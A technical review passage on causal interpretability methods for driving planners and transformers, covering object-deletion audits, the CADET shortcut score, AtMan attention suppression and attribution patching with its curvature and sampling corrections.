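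The savings from caching depend on where the planner spends its time. In UniAD, a planner with separate modules for detection, mapping and forecasting, the planning head takes 9.7 of 465.1 ms, according to *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024). Fifty re-runs of the head add 485 ms. If the object has to be deleted before the modules that forecast motion and occupancy, those must run again too, so each re-run takes about 106 ms and fifty add 5.3 seconds. The planner in *DualAD* (2024) has a planning head that takes 39 ms, twice as long as its image backbone, so fifty re-runs would add almost two seconds.

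Some planners have no object queries to delete. UAD, which appears with UniAD in the same runtime comparison, has a planning head that takes only 1.5 ms, but it has no detection module. The planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) compresses the camera images into a few tokens that describe the whole scene.

If the planner uses queries, a graphics card can process the fifty altered versions as one batch. In the invented example, this adds between 5 and 250 ms, depending on the card's spare capacity. Batching is easier here than with complete runs because the copies differ only in a short list of queries and can share the stored image features. Testing fewer objects also saves time. With five candidates, the total is 80 + 6 × 5 = 110 ms, only 25 ms more than an ordinary decision.

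### Choosing which objects to test

Attention weights are a convenient way to choose candidates for removal, since the model has already computed them. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) tested candidates chosen this way, using a convolutional network with an added attention step that predicted steering from a single front camera. They grouped the image areas with high attention into blobs, set the pixels in one blob at a time to zero, and kept a blob only if the steering prediction got worse.

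On two datasets, 62% and 58% of the blobs failed this test. One reason is that a network has to attend to a place before it can rule that place out. Kim and Canny's network, for example, attended to trees and bushes in parts of the image where road signs often stand. The test would also discard a blob that pulls the steering in the wrong direction, because masking it improves the prediction, even though that blob is a cause too.

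Filtering removes false candidates but can't recover causes that attention missed. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) measured both kinds of error on PlanT 2.0, a transformer planner that takes a list of objects as input instead of camera images. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn, recorded how much the planned speed and path changed, and compared that change with the attention the object had received.

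On straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, attention summed over all heads and layers found that object 98.3% of the time. In scenes with two relevant objects, attention found only about half of them, both on multi-lane roads and at intersections. These figures are for the setting with the best recall. At the setting with the best precision, 48% to 82% of the selected objects were irrelevant, depending on road type. In one intersection scene, attention picked the car directly ahead, which was already leaving, and missed the one crossing the planner's path. A shortlist based on attention would therefore often leave out the second cause, which may be the more dangerous one.

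A small model trained on earlier removals or insertions could produce the shortlist instead. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026) trained one in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*. It takes 0.9 ms per object on an ordinary processor, while the systems they list take 127 to 160 ms to compute a new path. The model covers only one T-junction so far.

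### What a deletion measures

Deleting an object can change the plan merely by changing the positions of other objects in the planner's input list. PlanT 2.0 attaches a position number to each entry, so the order of the list affects the output. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found that reordering alone can shift the planned speed by 2.0 m/s and the path by 1.5 metres (the 99th percentiles). They counted an object as relevant only if removing it had a larger effect than this on speed or path. This threshold filters out noise from reordering, but it also excludes an object whose only effect is to slow the car by 1.5 m/s, more than 5 km/h. Blanking an entry in place preserves the order, but gives the planner an entry of a kind that may not have appeared in its training data.

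Redundancy causes the opposite error. Lusvarghi and colleagues describe a car that wants to turn left while two other cars approach, each of which is reason enough to wait. Removing either one changes nothing, so single removals would suggest that neither matters. They start from an empty road and add one object at a time, which correctly shows that both cars matter. This takes as many runs as removal, but it measures what each object would do alone rather than its effect in this scene. Removing objects in pairs stays closer to the real scene. With a 5 ms planning head, testing all 1,225 pairs of fifty objects takes about six seconds, while testing the ten pairs among five candidates takes 50 ms. Shapley values go further by averaging an object's effect over many combinations of the others, but they require much more computation.

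Moving an object can expose mistakes that removing it cannot. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) moved a construction site from the planner's own lane to the opposite one, and the planner still steered around it as if it were in the way. They also deleted the traffic cones behind the warning sign but left the sign, and the planner no longer reacted. The planner had learned to respond to the cones wherever they were.

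Deleting the construction site changes the planner's path in both positions, although the planner should respond to the site in only one of them. An automatic audit can't distinguish the two cases by the size of the change, so it needs a second source of information about which objects ought to matter.

### Adding a physics score

*CADET* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this information from the geometry of the scene. The method flags objects that strongly influence the plan but are physically unlikely to affect the car. It needs no training and leaves the planner frozen.

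The influence part is a cached deletion. For each object i, they measure the distance r between the original path and the path without the object, then divide by the largest such distance in the frame:

Iᵢ = rᵢ / max r.

The physics part uses the detector's own output:

ρᵢ = cᵢ × max(πᵢ, τᵢ) × ωᵢ.

Here c is the detector's confidence that the object exists. The path relevance π measures how much the object, or its predicted movement, overlaps the corridor the car is about to drive through. The urgency τ rises towards 1 as the time to collision shrinks and is 0 for objects not on a collision course. The weight ω depends on the type of object and can be higher for pedestrians and cyclists.

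The two parts combine into one score,

scoreᵢ = Iᵢ × (1 − ρᵢ) × (1 + λσᵢ),

where σ measures how much the object's influence varies between environments such as sun, rain and night, and λ sets how much that counts. A hard gate then resets the score to zero for every object with ρ of at least 0.6, so that the method never flags an object it considers a plausible cause. Anything that still scores above 0.5 gets flagged.

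This example uses an invented frame and leaves out the last factor. The van ahead has I = 1 and ρ = 0.8, so the gate keeps it from being flagged. A car parked in a side street has I = 0.9 and ρ = 0.05, so it scores 0.86 and is flagged. A tree with I = 0.01 scores almost nothing because the planner ignores it.

Because each change is divided by the largest change in the frame, some object gets I = 1 in every frame, even on a quiet road where no object's removal moves the path by more than a few centimetres. A flag therefore means that an irrelevant object affects the path more than most other objects in that frame, but the effect may still be small.

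### A planner with planted shortcuts

Guo and colleagues wrote a simple mock planner with two planted shortcuts so they could check results against known answers. The planner brakes for pedestrians, vehicles on a collision course and vehicles cutting in, but it also brakes for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunshine. They ran it on 400 synthetic scenes with about 1,790 objects in total, of which about 265 were cases of a planted shortcut.

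The table compares the combined score with three other rules. The influence-only rule flags every object whose removal changes the plan a lot, and the physics-only rule flags every object with a low ρ. The third rule flags influential types of object whose influence differs between sun, rain and night, on the theory that real causes work the same way everywhere. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were planted shortcuts, recall is the share of planted shortcuts that the rule flagged, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

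| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with the strongest noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence only | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Physics only | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Variation between environments | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Combined score | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Influence alone fails because the planner responds to mailboxes as strongly as to real hazards. Mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for vehicles in or entering the car's path and 0.75 for pedestrians. The physics-only rule flags every roadside tree, even though the planner ignores them. Comparing environments misses the mailboxes, because the planner brakes for them in any weather. It also wrongly flags pedestrians, because the planner appropriately drives more cautiously around them at night.

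The benchmark favours the combined score because the planted shortcuts are mostly static objects beside the road, which the physics score rates as irrelevant. The labels and the method therefore use similar criteria for what counts as a cause. The result shows that combining influence with geometry works when geometry is the right criterion, but real traffic also has causes outside the car's path, such as an oncoming driver flashing headlights or a ball rolling out between parked cars that hasn't yet reached the lane.

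Detecting shortcuts that look physically plausible requires the variation term σ. In a separate test on 2,000 artificial agents, influence and physics together found only 19% of the agents that looked plausible but influenced the plan inconsistently, and adding σ raised this to 77%. However, measuring σ requires repeated estimates for the same object in different conditions, which an audit of single frames cannot provide.

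### Stability through deletion

Guo and colleagues also tested whether deleting the flagged objects makes the planner more robust. They score stability as 1 minus the average change in the plan after altering physically irrelevant objects, so a planner scores 1 if these alterations never change its plan.

But deleting most of the scene also produces a score near 1. The physics-only rule deleted 67% of all objects and scored 1.00 on the mock planner because it had removed the objects that the test then altered. Guo and colleagues added a second version of the test that inserts new objects instead. Deleting by the physics-only rule still gave a higher result, 0.99 against 0.97 for the combined score, which deleted only 13% of objects. Without any deletion, the planner scored 0.82.

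Guo and colleagues also measure how often the planner responds in the right direction when a genuine hazard changes, because a planner that received no objects would be perfectly stable but would hit pedestrians. The influence-only rule does badly on this test. It deletes real hazards along with shortcuts, which cut the rate of correct responses from 0.69 to 0.17. The rate stayed at 0.69 under the physics-only rule, because the test defines a genuine hazard by a high ρ and that rule never deletes an object with a high ρ. However, 72% of the objects it deleted had never influenced the planner, so as an audit it reveals little about this particular planner. This weakness shows up only in the rule's precision and in the number of objects it removes.

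### The audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues ran a test on a real planner, SparseDrive (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024). It represents each detected road user by a feature vector and a box, and plans the car's path together with the predicted paths of those road users. The audit covered 4,016 object queries, about fifty per frame, in 81 frames from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. For each query, they set the feature vector to zero in the stored detector output and re-ran the planning head.

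SparseDrive responded mostly to relevant objects. Removing an object with a high physics score changed the planned path by 4.6% on average, 9.5 times as much as removing one with a low score. But removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by 4.8% on average, about as much as removing a typical relevant one.

This last comparison is between a maximum and an average. In one breakdown of the audit, only 64 objects across all 81 frames counted as relevant and more than 3,000 as irrelevant, or about forty irrelevant objects per frame. The largest of forty small effects will usually be well above their average, even if most of them are noise. The finding still matters for the frames concerned, because the path did move. It is weaker evidence that SparseDrive has learned specific shortcuts, which would require the same kind of object to have the same effect repeatedly.

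The deletions were also incomplete. SparseDrive initializes its representation of the car itself from an average over the front camera's image features, which Sun and colleagues included partly to cover obstacles that the detector misses. A deleted van ahead still contributes to that average. Guo and colleagues describe zeroing the feature vector but not the box, so the planner may also have kept the van's position. A roadside object that fits none of the detector's categories never gets a query. If SparseDrive relied on mailboxes, it would do so through the image average, and this audit could not detect it. Detecting it requires removing the mailbox photorealistically from the image and then running the complete model.

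Guo and colleagues also cleared SparseDrive's memory of earlier frames before each test. This makes the audit repeatable, but it differs from normal driving, where the planner uses that memory.

The paper reports a time of 0.025 ms per agent, which is easy to mistake for the time SparseDrive needs. The figure appears with the results for the mock planner, a small program without a neural network. At that rate, all 4,016 deletions in SparseDrive would have taken a tenth of a second, whereas Guo and colleagues say the real audit takes minutes on one 16 GB graphics card. If it took two minutes, for example, that would be 30 ms per object, or 1.5 seconds for a frame with fifty objects. At that speed, the audit could be used to check a planner before release, but it would be too slow to keep up with the smaller version of SparseDrive, which produces nine plans a second on faster hardware.

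### Masking objects while the car drives

Guo and colleagues also propose using the flags at run time, by deleting the flagged objects and letting the car follow the new plan. They describe the overhead as one additional forward pass, but that counts only the final plan. The flags depend on each object's influence in the current frame, which has to be measured first by removing the objects one at a time. In the invented example with a 5 ms planning head, a masked plan takes 80 + 52 × 5 = 340 ms without batching, four times as long as an ordinary decision.

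Screening objects by physics score first saves little computation in an audit for shortcuts, because the objects the screen would skip are the ones the audit needs to test, and they are the large majority. Screening works well when an investigator wants to know why the car braked and can skip everything far from its path.

On the 81 nuScenes frames, masking had small effects. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took.

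| Version of SparseDrive | Objects deleted per frame | Path error | Collisions | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 0.89 m | 0.00% | 0.887 |
| Masked by influence only | 2.26 | 0.99 m | 0.16% | 0.881 |
| Masked by combined score | 1.63 | 0.96 m | 0.08% | 0.896 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that path error does not show whether a planner relies on real causes, since it changed by less than 0.1 metres while the planner's dependencies changed. This may well be right, because a car's own speed largely determines where it will be in the next three seconds. But the figures would fit equally well if masking had simply made the plans slightly worse. Stability rose by only 0.009, and they call even that an upper bound, because the same physics score selects both the objects to delete and the objects that the stability test alters. No one tested the masked planner in a simulator,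 where its commands would have affected what happened next.

The serious risk is that the physics score depends on the detector. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the detector's confidence is only 0.3 because just part of the body is visible. The pedestrian is right in the car's path, so π = 1, and an invented weight of 1.2 for pedestrians gives ρ = 0.36, which is below the gate's threshold of 0.6. If the planner is braking mainly because of this pedestrian, then I = 1 and the score is 0.64, above the threshold for a flag. The planner is right to brake, but the method deletes the pedestrian because the detector's confidence is low, and the car stops braking.

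The gate's guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the detector's boxes, speeds and confidences. The score worked well in the synthetic scenes, where the added noise was random, but detector errors on half-hidden pedestrians are systematic and occur where braking matters most. Even with good detections, the score occasionally flagged a slow, distant vehicle that was about to cut in, because the vehicle did not yet look like a hazard.

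A controller could compute both plans and follow the more cautious one. This would prevent the worst outcome, but the car would still brake for mailboxes, which is the main problem masking is meant to fix. It seems better to run the audit offline, have people review the flagged objects, and correct confirmed shortcuts by retraining with methods such as *CausalVAD*. The audit would still miss objects that the planner wrongly ignores, such as the warning sign without cones that PlanT 2.0 failed to react to, because they have no influence to flag.

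### Suppressing tokens instead of objects

A driving VLA without object queries still has tokens for patches of the image. *ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb et al., 2023) reduces the attention that a model pays to one token and measures how the output changes. The method needs no gradients, which saves the memory a backward pass would use.

In each attention step, the model computes a raw score for every pair of tokens and converts the scores into weights with a softmax. AtMan multiplies all raw scores for attention to the chosen token by 0.1, in every head and every layer, and measures how much less likely the original output becomes. In one example, a language model continues "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with "fries". Suppressing "burgers" raises the loss for "fries" from 1.72 to 14.2, more than suppressing any other word.

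Multiplying a token's raw attention score by 0.1 suppresses the token only if the score is positive. A score of 3 falls to 0.3, but a score of −2 rises to −0.2, so the token gets more attention than before. Deiseroth and colleagues found that removing tokens completely gave worse explanations.

Suppressing a single image patch rarely changes the output, because neighbouring patches show the same object. AtMan therefore also suppresses all tokens whose initial embeddings are similar to that of the chosen one (cosine similarity of at least 0.7), each in proportion to its similarity. This handles redundancy within one object, and it clearly improved the results on images. But if two different cars each force a stop, suppressing one would still leave the other to force it, so neither would appear to matter unless their patches happened to look alike.

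On a set of 27,871 photographs, AtMan reached an average precision of 65.5%, compared with 60.5% for the best gradient method tested. On text questions the gap was only one point, 73.7% against 72.7%. The image scores measure how well the highlighted patches match outlines that people drew around the named object. They don't measure causal fidelity. If a model recognised a boat by the water around it, a faithful explanation would highlight the water and score lower.

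AtMan uses little more memory than an ordinary forward pass, while the gradient method it was compared with more than doubled the memory requirement and did not fit a 34-billion-parameter model into 80 GB. However, AtMan is slower because it needs one forward pass per token. It also changes attention from the first layer on, so it cannot reuse cached computation from any part of the transformer. Explaining an image of 144 tokens took one to three seconds of computing even in batches of 16, about ten times as long as the gradient method.

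Deiseroth and colleagues tested models that write text. For a driving VLA, one would instead measure the change in the path, and could suppress all of an object's patches together to reduce the number of passes. At half a second per decision, testing twenty objects one after another would still take ten seconds. That is acceptable for an investigation on a computer with little spare memory, but a backward pass is much faster if the stored activations fit in memory.

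## Estimating many interventions from one gradient

Attribution patching uses the gradients from one backward pass to estimate what activation patching would measure for every component. The estimates can be badly wrong, and researchers have proposed several ways to correct them.

### From a gradient to an estimated effect

Let a be a component's activation in the original run, a′ its activation on the contrasting input, and δ = a′ − a the change that a patch would make. Exact patching measures

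Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

If M is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives M(a + δ) = M(a) + g·δ + terms in δ², δ³ and so on, where g is the gradient of M at a. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

Δ ≈ g·δ.

Suppose a patch would change a two-number activation from (2, 5) to (1, 5.5), and the gradient of the planned speed is (0.8, −0.4). The estimated effect is 0.8 × (−1) + (−0.4) × 0.5 = −1.0 m/s.

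Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* after working on it with colleagues at Anthropic. One forward pass on each of the two inputs gives δ for every component, and one backward pass gives every g. Each component then needs only a small multiplication. For the image transformer's 156 components, the whole calculation takes about 0.28 seconds instead of 11, and doing it for the 37,000 neurons takes hardly any longer.

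A backward pass starts from a single number, so planned speed and sideways position each need a separate pass. Averaging over a hundred pairs of inputs takes about 28 seconds, a hundred times as long as one pair.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared gradient estimates with exact patching on a small language model that completes code documentation. The two correlated weakly (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. Yet across three tasks, ranking connections by these estimates recovered the known mechanisms better overall than a slower search based on exact patching.

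### Where the gradient misleads

A saturating function is one that flattens out, so that further changes to its input hardly affect its output. Let a planner's braking depend on one activation z:

B(z) = 6 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) m/s².

The curve is steepest at z = 0 and nearly flat at both ends. A pedestrian ahead produces z = 4 and braking of 5.89 m/s². On the contrasting input, z is 0 and braking is 3.00 m/s², so the exact effect of the patch is −2.89 m/s². But the slope at z = 4 is only 0.106, so the estimate is 0.106 × (−4) = −0.42 m/s², about a seventh of the true effect.

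Patching in the other direction, from z = 0 to z = 4, causes the opposite error. The slope at z = 0 is 1.5, so the estimate is +6.00, about twice the true effect of +2.89. Syed and colleagues found that their largest overestimates came from curves like this one, which start steep and then flatten.

Saturation is a particular concern in driving. A planner that is already braking about as hard as it can is probably on the flat part of such a curve, where the gradient understates the influence of the object that made it brake.

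Attention can also saturate. Once a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, small changes to its inputs barely change the weights, although a full patch might shift them entirely to another token. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified this as a common reason attribution patching misses important components.

The gradient estimate can also fail when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of +0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true total, and the component is easily missed.

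Syed and colleagues point out that attribution patching fails when M has a gradient of zero, as it does when M is at its minimum in the original run. For a planner, the squared distance from the original path is zero before any intervention and can only rise, so every component gets an estimate of zero. The object-deletion audit of SparseDrive measured effects by distance from the original path. A gradient version would need a signed measure instead, such as planned speed or sideways position.

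### Older repairs

Kramár and colleagues fixed both failures in a method called AtP\*. For saturated attention, they compute the exact attention weights after each change to a head's inputs and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all heads together, this takes less computation than two forward passes.

One way to handle cancellation between direct and indirect effects is to block the gradient through one layer at a time, compute a new set of estimates with each layer blocked, and average their absolute values. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect exposes the direct one. This takes one extra backward pass per layer, or about as much computation as 24 forward passes for a 12-layer model. The method helped less when estimates were averaged over many inputs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular input.

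They then measure the exact effect of patching each of the components with the largest estimates. This catches false positives with little compute, but it misses any component whose estimate is too small to be selected. They patch random groups of the remaining components to bound the size of any effects they might have missed.

Integrated gradients, an older method, handles saturation by collecting gradients along the way from one input to the other. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). For an input x and a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, feature i receives

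(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x.

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the braking example, averaging the slopes at just two points, z = 3 and z = 1, gives −2.90, close to the true value of −2.89.

*TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a driving model's planned path across seven camera views. In one scene, the attribution map for one version of the model highlights a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user at the front left more clearly than the map for another version does. This comparison is qualitative, and only an intervention could confirm that the planned path depends on that road user.

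Integrated gradients can also estimate the effects of patches inside a model. Moving one component along its path while holding the others fixed recovers its exact patching effect, given enough steps. However, taking ten steps for each of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Llama-3.1-8B requires 10,240 forward passes and as many backward passes per input, while exact patching needs only 1,026 forward passes. Moving all components together takes ten forward and ten backward passes, but it mixes each component's own effect with its interactions with the others.

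### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, start from the next term of the Taylor expansion. They split the error of the first-order estimate into

Δ − g·δ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. The remainder Φ is at most L‖δ‖³/6 in size, where L limits how fast the curvature can change along the path of the patch. For small patches, the quadratic term therefore makes up most of the error, and adding it to the estimate should remove most of the error:

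corrected estimate = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

For an activation of 4,096 numbers, H has about 17 million entries, but there is no need to compute them all. The first backward pass gives g. Multiplying g by δ gives a single number, and a second backward pass from that number gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ. Multiplying Hδ by δ completes the term. On the language model Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching.

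Zhang and Wang also use the quadratic term as a warning. Their reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|),

the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Applied to the braking function, the correction and the score give mixed results:

| Change in z | Exact effect (m/s²) | First-order estimate | With quadratic term | Reliability score |
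|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | −2.89 | −0.42 | −1.24 | 1.9 |
| 0 to 4 | +2.89 | +6.00 | +6.00 | 0 |
| 2 to −6 | −5.27 | −5.04 | −20.4 | 3.0 |

For the patch from 4 to 0, the score correctly signals an error and the correction helps, but it recovers less than half of the true effect. At z = 0 the curvature is zero, so the score is 0 even though the estimate is twice as large as it should be. In the last row, the first-order estimate was nearly right by chance, and the correction changes it to −20.4, although this planner's braking can never change by more than 6.

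The correction overshoots when a patch is so large that the curvature at the starting point no longer describes the rest of the path. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and quadratic term at the start of each. This shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². With five steps, the estimate in the last row becomes −5.44, close to the true value of −5.27.

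Much of the curvature comes from the network after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

The tests used language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the name task, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the contrasting input swaps the names. In the factual task, the model must give a known fact, and the contrasting input replaces one word with a random one. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

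| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step correction removed 82% of the error in the name task. On Pythia-410M, where the name swap changes the activations too much for a single step, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, and five steps reduced it to only slightly below its original level. The factual results are also discouraging, since the error on both large models was still about half the range of true effects after five steps.

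One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated this effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, low enough for an investigator to overlook it. The head's reliability score of 1.32 indicated that the estimate might be unreliable, and the one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

### What screening saves

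Zhang and Wang recommend computing first-order estimates for all components and correcting only those with a high reliability score. On GPT-2, they report that this achieves 97% of the benefit of correcting every component with 28% of the compute.

But computing the reliability score R for a component includes computing δᵀHδ, so anyone who has scored every component can correct them all with one addition each. Leaving the low-scoring ones uncorrected saves only those additions. The 28% figure can't include a separate score computation for every head, because that alone would take as much computation as the full correction.

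Their timing of the workflow has the same gap. For 32,491 connections in GPT-2, plain attribution patching took 1.6 seconds and full correction took 5.8 seconds. Their estimate of about 1.9 seconds for correcting only the 7% of connections with high scores leaves out the time needed to identify those connections.

Zhang and Wang also describe a single batched product that covers all components in two backward passes, which would make the scores cheap. This product applies all the patches at once. Component i's share of it is

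δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + the sum of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ over all other components j.

Only the first term comes from patching component i alone. The rest come from its interactions with other patches, which exact patching would not make at the same time. These interactions can be large. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that, across the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, the root of the sum of the squared interaction terms was a median of 77 times as large as the head's own term.

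Computing each component's own term separately takes one Hessian-vector product per component. In the same study, one product took about as long as 15 exact patches, although the patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time. There is little reason to correct selected components this way, because the product only improves the estimate, while an exact patch gives the true effect.

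Timings on Gemma-2-9B also support this. Plain attribution patching took about 0.3 seconds for a layer of 14,336 neurons, and correcting 256 of them individually took about 19 seconds. The five-step version took about 169 seconds for those 256, whereas patching all 14,336 exactly took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task. The score can still save computation if it comes from the batched product and is used only to choose which components to patch exactly, but interactions will then make it noisier.

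### Learning from a few exact patches

Zhang and colleagues therefore use exact patches to correct the estimates. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the fact that many components on the same input have errors with the same sign, so measuring a few errors helps correct the rest. For one layer and one input, it works as follows:

1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the components by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and draw eight at random from each, 64 in total.
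3. Patch these 64 exactly and take the median of their errors (exact effect minus estimate).
4. Patch the 192 remaining components with the largest estimates exactly.
5. Keep the 256 exact values and add the median error to all other estimates.

The correction uses the median error rather than the mean because a few components have very large errors. If five sampled errors are 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 6.0, the median is 0.4 but the mean is 1.52, and adding the mean would make most of the estimates less accurate. Sampling the components at random also matters. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the 256 components with the largest estimates, the corrected estimates had larger errors in eight of nine settings, because components with large estimates do not have typical errors.

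On three tasks with Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with a good alternative that uses the same running time for exact patches of the largest estimates and leaves the rest unchanged. The reductions were 11 to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% on Qwen3-32B, where Guided-AP measured only 1% of the neurons in each layer. It learns from the input under study, so it needs no earlier data.

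These percentages describe the error over all neurons in a layer, most of which have little effect. In a timing comparison on Gemma-2-9B, the errors of plain attribution patching added up to only 1.4 to 1.8% of the total effect, and Guided-AP reduced this to 0.7 to 1.2%. Both Guided-AP and the alternative found the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, so an investigator who only wants the main causes would gain little from the correction.

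A second version of Guided-AP corrects estimates of average effects over many inputs. It makes 1,600 exact patches on 50 calibration prompts, calculates the average error in the estimates for each patched component, and adds this to the component's average estimate on later prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the estimated average effects by 75% for Qwen3-8B and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B, without any exact patches on the later prompts.

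Zhang and colleagues project that, in the cases where calibration helps, it saves more time than it takes after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. In shorter analyses, it is better to spend the time computing exact patches for the largest estimates. A car recording ten frames a second collects 2,700 frames in four and a half minutes, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The correction also applies to a component's average effect rather than its effect in any one frame, so calibration would suit an audit of many recorded drives better than a live explanation.

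The calibration can also make estimates worse. On the name task, it made the estimated average effects for Qwen2.5-7B 52% less accurate. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias. They had measured components on the prompts where their estimated effects were largest, and the errors on those prompts may not have been typical.

These results for the curvature correction and Guided-AP all come from language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, rather than from a vehicle or a driving planner.

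### Attribution patching in robot models

The closest evidence comes from work on robot arms. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) applies attribution patching to the vision-language-action models π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The experiments used 10,000 recorded time steps from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and ran offline on one data-centre graphics card.

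They made the contrasting input by changing only the instruction, not the images. The changes ranged from using a synonym to leaving the instruction empty, and included a more general word, a reversed direction ("left" for "right") and an object that was not in the scene. For each layer of the part that generates the movement, they estimated how much the attention output affected the model's error relative to the recorded movement. They then checked some of the layers with exact patching.

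In GR00T N1.7, the estimates correlated closely with the exact effects (0.946), but in π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the changed instruction reversed a direction, attribution patching estimated effects close to zero or slightly positive for several layers of π0.5, while exact patching found strongly negative effects. An engineer who relied on the estimates would have dismissed layers with large effects.

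Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects accumulate over the layers between the patch and the output, which fits their finding that the gap in π0.5 was largest in early layers. Patching a whole layer's attention output is also a larger change than patching one neuron, so a linear estimate is more likely to be inaccurate. But the linear estimate passed the same test in GR00T N1.7. The two models differ in several ways, and the study can't show which difference matters.

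A driving VLA could behave like either model. The only way to find out is to compare the estimates with exact patches on the planner itself. The comparison should include frames where the planner brakes hard, because saturation is most likely there.

### Gradients in a moving car

The planner already runs the original forward pass, so attribution patching adds one forward pass and one backward pass, or about 0.2 seconds at 69 milliseconds a pass. That would fit in the 0.39 seconds that LTF left free on Huang and colleagues' test vehicle.

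Memory may be the harder requirement to meet. Suppose a driving VLA has 32 layers and processes 3,000 tokens, each represented by 4,096 two-byte numbers. One such array takes 25 MB. If the backward pass needs ten of these arrays per layer, the total is 7.9 GB. Storing fewer arrays and recomputing the others reduces this, but adds up to one forward pass of computation.

The software in a car may also be unable to compute gradients. Engineers usually convert a finished model into a form that supports only forward passes, merging operations and rounding numbers to fewer bits. Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradients therefore often have to come from the original model, which may not behave exactly like the converted one in the car.

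Merged operations can block interventions even when no gradients are used. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) describes an attempt to change a driving VLA's attention while it ran. The software used a merged attention operation for the text, so the intervention reached only the part that outputs the path. The lack of change in the written reasoning therefore does not show that the reasoning was independent of the attended objects.

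Each frame also needs a contrasting input. In a recorded drive, an engineer can edit the camera images, as *What Do They See?* (2026) does with individual objects, but a moving car would have to produce a convincing edit within milliseconds. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a contrasting input by looking for directions shared by the gradients of several paraphrases of a prompt. They rank components by how strongly they contribute to these directions. The method still needs the paraphrases, and they tested it only on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M.

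Planners with object queries don't need a second image, because the contrasting value for each query can be a vector of zeros, as in the deletion audit. One backward pass through the planning head, from the planned speed to the queries, then estimates the effect of deleting each object. With the invented timings used earlier (80 ms for the backbone and detector, 5 ms for the planning head) and 10 ms for the backward pass, this takes about 80 + 5 + 10 = 95 ms for fifty objects, compared with 335 ms for fifty exact deletions. Exact deletions of the five objects with the largest estimates would bring the total to 120 ms.

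Setting a whole query to zero is a large change, though, so saturation is likely to make these estimates inaccurate. The exact deletions will identify any shortlisted object that has little effect, but the shortlist may omit a pedestrian who has already caused the planner to brake fully. It would be safer to run exact deletions on every object near the planned path, whatever its gradient, and use the estimates only to choose among the others.

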